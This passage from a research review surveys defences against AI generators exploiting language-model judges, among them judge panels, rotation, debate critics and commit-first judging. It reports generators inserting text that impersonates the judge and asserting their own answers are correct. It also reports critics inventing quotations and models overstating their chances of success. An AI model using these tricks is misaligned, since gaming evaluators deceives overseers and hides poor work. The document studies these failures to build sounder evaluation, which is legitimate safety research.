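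A judge that trusted confidence would therefore do worst when comparing candidates from different generators. It would prefer Ministral's guesses to Qwen's, although Qwen's succeeded more often. Among candidates from one generator, confidence would be a weak clue to success. JET shows a similar pattern. When the proposing model scored its own programs after reading the records of their attempts, the programs it selected averaged 0.78 by its own scores but only 0.61 in true reward. They were still nearly as good as the best it had produced, which averaged 0.63.

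In the word game, candidates that survived selection had no more accurate self-reports than those that did not, and a parent's accuracy did not predict its offspring's. This is unsurprising, because survival depended only on the words' ranks. The search already worked like a loop with a judge that sees only the artefact, so inflated confidence did not help a candidate survive. The models overstated their chances anyway, which suggests that hiding self-descriptions from the judge removes the reward for inflating them but does not make them accurate.

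Pan, Zhou and Hu warn that using the reports in selection would make the reports a target. They suggest, but did not test, selecting on the accuracy of reports in a way the generator cannot observe, or grading accuracy on proposals that are not used in selection.

### Passing a parent's reasons to its descendants

In the same searches, a new candidate's prompt usually included its parent's reasons. To test whether these reasons mattered, the researchers replayed 754 steps, changing only the reasons in the prompt. They ran each step with the parent's real reasons, an unrelated candidate's reasons, filler text of the same length, and no reasons.

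The real reasons produced no measurable benefit. Compared with giving no reasons, they worsened the rank by an estimated 50 places, with a 95 per cent interval from no difference to 279 places worse. Compared with filler, the estimated difference was zero, and the interval included a benefit of up to 242 places. Ranks ran to almost 80,000, so even a 242-place benefit would be small for early guesses, though it could matter near the end of a game.

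The first proposed word matched the one from the replay with the real reasons in about 15 or 16 per cent of cases, whichever replacement the researchers used. These figures are harder to interpret because the model's output is partly random, so we would also need to know how often two replays with the same real reasons agree.

A designer could probably remove a parent's reasons from this search without harm. This result doesn't extend to a judge's rationale, because the generator wrote these reasons itself after choosing its words, and they contained no information about how the words had scored. The same method could test a judge's rationales in a search for interesting ideas. The search could run with the judge's real rationales, with rationales written for other candidates, and with none, while blinded human raters assessed the results. If unrelated rationales raised the judge's scores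 as much as real ones, the generator would be learning the judge's taste rather than correcting particular faults.

### What the judge still needs

Some self-descriptions help a judge interpret what it is evaluating. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that hiding an agent's account of its own reasoning can reduce the share of real successes that judges recognize by up to 13 percentage points.

Another part of Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak's study shows the harm of hiding too much from the judge. They hid material that the answer had to respect, then had the generator revise its answer using the judge's feedback. In instruction-following tasks, the judge did not see the request. For factual questions, it saw the question but not the supporting information, and for mathematics, it saw the solution but not the problem. They scored the revisions with automatic checks against known requirements or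 answers.

| | Instructions: requirements met | Factual questions: correct answers | Mathematics: correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from a judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Feedback from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No feedback, only "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact report from the automatic check | 90% | 81% | 91% |

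The clearest harm was in instruction following. After feedback from the judge that could not see the request, the generator broke 331 requirements it had previously met and fixed only 90. With no feedback, it broke 56 and fixed 98. In a three-round version with 300 answers, the share of requirements met fell after every round, from 85 to 68 per cent.

A judge that sees an answer but not the request is an extreme case, so Kumar and colleagues also showed the judge the request with the checkable requirements removed. One round of its feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points. On factual questions, feedback from the judge without the material did about as badly as revising with no feedback, and its effect on mathematics was within the margin of error. Some of the damage therefore comes from revision itself, especially in mathematics, where an unexplained instruction to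 revise made the generator abandon many correct solutions.

A more capable judge did not make up for missing evidence. In a separate test on 1,100 claims, three judges decided whether a document supported each claim. The best judge without the document reached a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, while the worst judge with the document reached 0.775.

Giving judges more context can also make them less accurate. When judges checked news summaries against the original article, also showing them a correct human-written summary lowered their balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. They seem to have marked down accurate sentences because the human summary had left them out. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer. Interesting ideas are more like summaries, since many different ones are acceptable. A judge shown an admired idea as the model answer might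 reject a good idea for not resembling it.

### Removing the praise and keeping the evidence

A less drastic defence leaves the self-description in place but stops the judge from treating it as proof. *OPD Before RL* (2026) deals with generators that learned to assert that their own answers are correct. It regrades such answers with a judge that is told not to reward these claims alone and must quote supporting text for each criterion. Because training produces many answers, a search for key phrases first selects which to re-examine. This saves effort but will miss claims in unfamiliar wording.

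Wahi proposes a judge with several roles, one of which lists what the artefact contains and may not comment on its quality. The other roles must argue from this list, and the final one checks criticisms against it before accepting them. For the construction-site task from OMNI-EPIC, this list would include a sphere moving in a circle but no dirt, even if the task's description mentioned dirt. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, the judge can collect such evidence itself by retrieving documents or inspecting files.

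A judge of novelty also needs to see earlier work. Removing the name and the songbirds from the "regret-driven rehearsal" proposal makes it easier to recognize as a repeat, but only if the judge sees the photograph method it copies.

Judges may not need the whole archive to make that comparison. When Kumar and colleagues' judge checked answers against a source, showing it only the most relevant 11 per cent preserved 98 per cent of its ability to find errors, with slightly more false alarms. But a novelty system has to find the relevant part of the archive first. Automated Capability Discovery uses the generator's description for this search. If a designer hid the description from the judge but still searched with it, the songbirds in it could still determine which earlier ideas the judge saw. To prevent this, the system would have to search by the program's code or the method's steps.

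That is possible for programs. For a research proposal that nobody has carried out, another model would first have to rewrite the description as a plain list of steps. That model might drop the detail that made the idea new, or repeat a claim that the generator had phrased as a step.

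## Defences that change who judges or how

A designer can also put several judges on a panel, switch between judges, add a critic that argues against each candidate, have the judge attempt the task before reading the candidate, or update the judge while the search runs.

### What averaging several judges removes

Suppose every judge on a panel scores a proposal at its real novelty plus an error, and the error has two independent parts. All the judges make the *shared* part alike, perhaps because none of them knows a certain old paper. The *private* part differs from judge to judge. If the search averages the scores of J judges, the private parts partly cancel but the shared part stays:

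variance of the average error = shared variance + private variance / J

In the earlier example, real novelty and the judge's error each had a variance of 1. Here the error has a shared part and a private part, each with a variance of 0.5, and the search keeps the best of 100 proposals.

| Judges averaged | Variance of the error | Winner's average real novelty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 1.97 |
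| Any number | More than 0.5 | At most 2.05 |
| A judge without errors | 0 | 2.51 |

Four judges give about 70 per cent of the improvement possible from averaging. The rest of the gap to 2.51 comes from the judges' shared error, which adding judges can't reduce. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, even an unlimited panel is only as accurate as 1/ρ judges with uncorrelated errors, which is two in this example. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured a correlation of 0.42 between leading models, which would put the limit at about 2.4, but nobody has measured the correlation for judgments of novelty.

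Averaging works well against a trick that fools only one judge. The trick in the earlier example added 4 to a judge's score and reduced real novelty by 1. If it fools one judge in four, it adds only 1 to the average, which the lost novelty cancels. But if it fools all four, it still adds 4. A candidate using the trick then wins about 84 per cent of searches through 1,000 candidates, up from about 73 per cent with one judge, because the average contains less noise and fewer ordinary candidates score highly by chance.

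### Why agreement is weak evidence

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that judges' scores alone can't justify trusting a verdict on which the judges agree. If every judge overrates proposals with a biological theme by one point, the scores are the same as if those proposals really were one point better. Disagreement between judges measures only the errors they don't share, so a panel can agree closely on a proposal that all its members misjudge.

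Finding the shared error therefore requires an outside measure of quality, and noise in that measure looks like an error shared by the whole panel. Two outside measures would solve this problem if their errors were unrelated. Afrin and Shihab tried two judges from different model families. The judges' scores correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended requests, which are closer to what a novelty judge has to assess.

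They also prove a limit on the damage selection can do. If the search keeps the candidate with the highest average score out of K, and v bounds the spread of the average error, the winner's score overstates its real quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset. The winner's quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice that amount. These limits grow slowly, by about 41 per cent from 100 candidates to 10,000.

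The limits are also loose. With four judges and 100 candidates, the limit on lost quality is 4.8, while the loss in the worked example is only 0.54. The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, which excludes the heavy-tailed errors of *Catastrophic Goodhart*. It covers a generator that adapts to earlier scores only if the judges' errors on its next proposal still meet the same conditions, and they don't when the generator is exploiting the judges.

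### Panels under selection and training

Researchers first tried this defence on reward models, the kind of judge that Gao and colleagues used. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste and others, and *Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Eisenstein and others, both tested ensembles of them. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary, ensembles often reduced overoptimization, particularly when their members already differed before fine-tuning. Some errors remained because every member made them. Verga and others (2024) extended the idea to evaluation by language models, proposing a "jury" of diverse models in place of a single judge.

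Afrin and Shihab measured how much panels of judges improve selection on school mathematics problems. A very small generator, with 360 million parameters, wrote up to 32 answers to each problem, and the researchers tried all 31 panels that five judges can form. The average of all five judges picked a correct answer for 10 per cent of 120 test problems, which was 2.8 percentage points more than the average for single judges (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). Five other ways to combine or choose judges, such as taking the lowest score, did not clearly beat the plain average. About 37 per cent of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so the panel picked a wrong answer for most of the problems it could have got right.

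Training puts more pressure on a panel. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The answer format suppressed reasoning, which kept the model's accuracy near 20 per cent. Over two rounds, the share of its answers that the model approved rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed flat.

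Zhou then had a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models mark the same answers, accepting one only if all three approved. The share of wrong answers that passed rose from about 44 to 65 per cent over the two rounds, averaged across three runs. When Zhou used this strict panel as the reward in training, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent, and the share accepted by a larger Qwen judge that played no part in training rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

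Zhou attributes the failure to all three judges responding to the same signal, how plausible an answer looks. If one signal determines every verdict, no voting rule in which extra approval can only help an answer will reject the most plausible wrong answers. The data support a weaker version of this explanation. In one run, the three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, but about 497 would have passed even if the judges had erred independently, because each judge alone accepted most wrong answers. Much of the failure therefore came from lenient judges. Training against the Qwen judge also made Llama and Gemma accept more wrong answers, which is better evidence of a shared weakness.

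Plain averaging didn't prevent exploitation in training either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained another Qwen3 model on the average verdict of four models, including the generator itself. Accuracy on school mathematics improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. In a similar run with only the generator as judge, late answers contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which call the answer correct instead of arguing for it.

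A small amount of outside information did much more than the extra judges. Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in the judge's prompt for 1 per cent of the training problems, and this largely prevented the collapse. That may have been enough because the reward was the logarithm of the judge's probability of answering "yes", which meant that an answer contradicting the one in the prompt could receive a very large penalty. With a reward of only 0 or 1, the judge might need the correct answer for more problems. Nobody seems to have tried the nearest equivalent in a search for ideas, which would be to have an expert look for the closest predecessor of one candidate in a hundred and show it to the judge.

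### Rotating judges or prompts

A designer can also use several judges one at a time, but each judge's private errors then affect the result in full. In the worked case, the best of 100 proposals has a real novelty of 1.77 in any single round, the same as with one judge, whereas averaging four judges' scores would give 1.97.

Rotating judges helps over several rounds because a trick must keep working on each new judge. Suppose again that the best-scoring tenth of each generation become parents, that children inherit a trick, and that four judges take turns.

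| The trick fools | Share of parents using it after four rounds of rotation | After four rounds of averaging |
|---|---|---|
| One judge of four | About 0.1% | About 1% |
| Two of four | 3–8%, depending on the order | About half |
| All four | More than 99% | More than 99% |

The trick starts at 1 per cent in every case. Rotation suppresses a trick that fools one judge because its users do well in one round and are nearly wiped out in the other three. Under averaging, the same trick neither gains nor loses. Neither defence affects a trick that works on every judge.

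This advantage depends on inheritance through selection. Training by many small updates responds to roughly the average of the rewards over time, so rotating judges should act much like averaging them, but with noisier rewards. If so, the collapse that Rentschler and Roberts saw with four averaged judges is the better guide to what would happen.

In *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe AgentTune, a software library with a form of rotation built in. Its judge draws a prompt at random for every call, so that a generator can't fit one fixed prompt. They recommend this judge mainly for evaluation after training, because calling it for every answer during training is slow. No known experiment isolates the effect of rotation, in AgentTune or any other system.

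Rotating prompts is probably a weaker defence than rotating models, because a model that doesn't know an old result will miss it however the question is worded. If each call draws a new prompt, a candidate may also beat others in its batch only because its prompt was more lenient. When Zhou had Llama and Mistral models judge the same programs, they rejected too many under a strict prompt and accepted far too many under a lenient one. Drawing one prompt for the whole batch would remove this advantage.

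### A critic trained to win the argument

In debate, a critic argues against each candidate, and the judge reads both before deciding. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on competition mathematics. They trained one model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, both as the generator, which writes a solution, and as the critic, which reads the solution and writes a short critique. The judge is a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stay fixed. It votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the remaining share. The correct answers are used only to measure accuracy, not for training.

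| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads the critique | 74.7% |
| Reward from the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the ordinary judge and the correct answers. Its effect late in training matters more, because a designer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge. These appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 per cent. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy held near its peak and this impersonation did not appear late in training.

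Slower training may explain part of that stability. Debate was less stable to train, so Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the ordinary runs' learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. Exploitation should then take more steps to appear, with or without a critic. Slower training doesn't explain the higher peak, however. When the judge was weakened, letting the generator answer the critique kept the judge accurate for longer than the critique alone did.

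The critic learned to exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and soon won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. One version of the instructions asked the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic learned to attack them anyway because only attacks earned reward. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Wells and others, which found that accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

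Two simpler designs failed. Critics that were not trained alongside the generator did no better than no critic, and sometimes did worse. The same problem may affect loops that only prompt a second model to object, and perhaps the two "analysts" that argue inside the repaired judge of *Debate as Reward*. The generator also exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it judged one, and some open-ended systems choose candidates by such comparisons.

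In a search for new ideas, a critic could help the judge by naming an earlier idea that the candidate repeats and that the judge's own search missed. The judge could then retrieve the source to check that it exists. But almost any idea resembles an earlier one, so a critic rewarded for every rejection would call every candidate derivative. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive arguments to be harder to resist in subjective fields.

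### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's most effective defence against the trained generator was to have the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, calls this commit-first judging. The judge still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the solution with the candidate in view, but 1.2 per cent when it had to write down its own answer first, with the candidate still visible.

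A judge whose own answer doesn't depend on the candidate answer accepts a wrong one only when it has made the same mistake itself. A judge that solves 93 per cent of the problems can therefore accept at most 7 per cent of wrong answers. In training, the judge accepted no wrong answers among about 380.

These were favourable conditions, since the judge could solve 93 per cent of the problems, while the generator, with its reasoning suppressed, got only a fifth right. On harder programming problems, Zhou had the judge pick the best of 16 programs and measured how far the judge's approval rate exceeded the share that passed hidden tests. Committing first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion, which usually got the problem wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

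Gozel examined the second kind of outcome more closely in a search for short Python programs. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs in each of twelve rounds, and the best two seeded the next round. Half of a program's score came from tests that the search could see, and the other half came from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged with the recommended settings of DeepEval, a widely used evaluation library. Hidden tests served as the independent measure. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each of two runs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

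| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merge number ranges that overlap or touch | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Read a length of time written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

Two other tasks showed no gap, because the generator solved them from the start. On the ranges task, the winning program merged the ranges 1–2 and 3–4, which do not touch. The ordinary judge quoted the faulty line and praised it. On the time task, Opus's own solution accepted malformed text, and commit-first judging then favoured programs that did the same.

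Before the runs, Gozel set a rule for deciding which tasks to admit, and it excluded all four. The generator solved one too easily for a gap to open, and the hidden tests for the other three were too coarse to measure a gap. Gozel ran the experiment anyway, reported every task and called the rule a design error. The exclusion matters little for the ranges task, since anyone can confirm that 1–2 and 3–4 do not touch. It matters more for a result from one run on the time task, where the programs ended with the same hidden score as the judge's own solution, 0.667. That task had only three hidden checks, so any program that failed just one would get that score.

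Search also explains less of the ranges result than it seems to. In the second run, only three of the 96 programs avoided the gap, so at least five of the first eight fell into it before any selection took place. The generator and judge are both Claude models and probably shared the misunderstanding from the start. By the definition used here, much of the result is shared error that selection preserved. Only 4 of 96 programs fooled a smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5.

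Gozel recommends testing a judge in advance by having it solve the tasks, which cost pennies. In three attempts each, Haiku solved the ranges task every time and Opus once, while neither ever solved the time task. Gozel concludes that this predicts where the defence is safe. For Opus on the ranges task, though, one success in three would have predicted failure more often than not. The defence worked there in both runs, and the judge commits to only one solution per run, so luck may have helped. (Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.)

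It's hard to see how commit-first judging would work for novelty. None of the 24 relevant judge configurations that Gozel found in popular evaluation software used it, even for tasks with definite answers. Gozel set aside three subjective configurations because answering in advance has no clear meaning for them. A judge could write down an interesting idea first, but accepting only proposals that match it would select ideas the judge already had. The judge could instead commit to a list of known ideas or a set of criteria before reading the proposal. Committed criteria, which Zhou leaves to future work, would stop a proposal from changing the standard, but the judge would still have to decide whether the proposal meets it.

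### Updating the judge during the search

Every judge described so far stays fixed while the generator adapts to it, except where the generator judges itself. Updating the judge could fix a weakness once someone has found it, and could keep the judge accurate on the kind of candidate the generator now produces. Liu and colleagues, whose generators learned to fool even the gold judge with invented policies, call for training judges adversarially and revising their prompts.

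Some evidence suggests that a judge must be updated as the generator changes. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trains one model, the evaluator, to write marking criteria for a generator's answers. On four benchmarks, the generator improved more with criteria from an evaluator trained on its current answers than with criteria from the previous version. Further training on old answers could make the evaluator worse. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge that adapted alongside its generator improved from 92.6 to 94.0 per cent on a fixed test of preferences. This shows that the judge had not forgotten how to assess ordinary answers, but a fixed test doesn't measure whether the current generator could fool it.

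Updating the judge also requires information from outside the training loop. Rentschler and Roberts compared a frozen judge with a live one that shared the generator's changing weights, and found little difference in accuracy. In longer runs, the live judge still rewarded wrong answers, and nothing in the training corrected its verdicts. When Lyu and colleagues blocked a judge's dominant flaw, the generator began exploiting another within 20 steps, so a single repair may not last long.

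Updating the judge creates a new problem for the archive, because scores from different dates are no longer comparable. Suppose the old judge overrated stories by one point and the new one doesn't. A story worth 6 entered the archive with a score of 7. A better story, worth 6.5, now scores 6.5, so the archive keeps the worse one. Progress charts can also mislead, since the average score may fall at the update while the stories improve, or rise because the new judge is more lenient. Testing for exploitation would require scoring candidates from the whole run with the same judge.

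*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) proposes a procedure for replacing the judge. The judge stays fixed between checkpoints. At each checkpoint, possible replacements compete with it on a fixed set of cases with objective or human labels, and they can earn credit for rejecting bad outputs that the old judge accepted. The system then re-scores old candidates with the new judge when it needs them. This makes comparisons between old and new candidates fair again, but it can't undo the influence of a bad candidate that has already served as a parent.

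If a system keeps using the same labelled cases to choose its judges, those cases can become a target too. *DecoEvo* (2026) accepts a change to its criteria only if at least one audit measure improves clearly and none gets noticeably worse. Because many of these decisions reuse the same cases, it reports final results on a separate set that none of them used. Teng and colleagues avoid this problem by improving their judge on labelled records and freezing it before the search begins. This keeps their scores comparable, but the judge can't adapt to anything the search discovers.

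Even human labels of novelty go out of date as the archive grows, so each labelled case would have to include the archive as it stood at the time of labelling. A new judge could then answer the same question as the person who labelled it.

### Results of the defences compared

The tests below measured correct answers, benchmark scores or matches with known papers. None measured whether a defence protects a judge that decides what is new.

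| Defence | Setting | Independent measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the judge's comments | Programs for a shopping agent (Teng and colleagues) | Exact reward from the shop | 0.661 without comments, 0.687 with them; difference uncertain |
| Splitting the verdict into requirements | Charts, software and other tasks (Zhao and colleagues) | None clearly separate from the search's judge | Scores rose; exploitation untested |
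| Several roles within one judge | 177 research ideas (Salimi and colleagues) | Experts' labels | No false matches accepted, but 70% of real ones missed |
| Averaging five judges | Best of 32 mathematics answers (Afrin and Shihab) | Correct answers | 2.8 points better than single judges |
| Averaging four judges | Training on mathematics (Rentschler and Roberts) | Correct answers | Accuracy still collapsed |
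| Showing the judge 1% of the answers | Training on mathematics (Rentschler and Roberts) | Correct answers | Collapse largely prevented |
| Requiring three judges to agree | Training on mathematics (Zhou) | Correct answers | Wrong answers accepted rose from 41% to 73% |
| Rotating judges or prompts | No isolated test found | None | Unknown |
| Debate with a trained critic | Training on mathematics (Kenton and colleagues) | Correct answers | Peak of 74.7% against 72.6%, and it lasted longer |
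| Committing to an answer first | Mathematics answers from a trained generator (Zhou) | Correct answers | Wrong answers accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2% |
| Committing to an answer first | Search for short programs (Gozel) | Hidden tests | Gap vanished on one task and grew on another |
| Updating the judge | Training on open-ended requests (*DynamicRubric*) | Four benchmarks | Better than the previous version of the judge |
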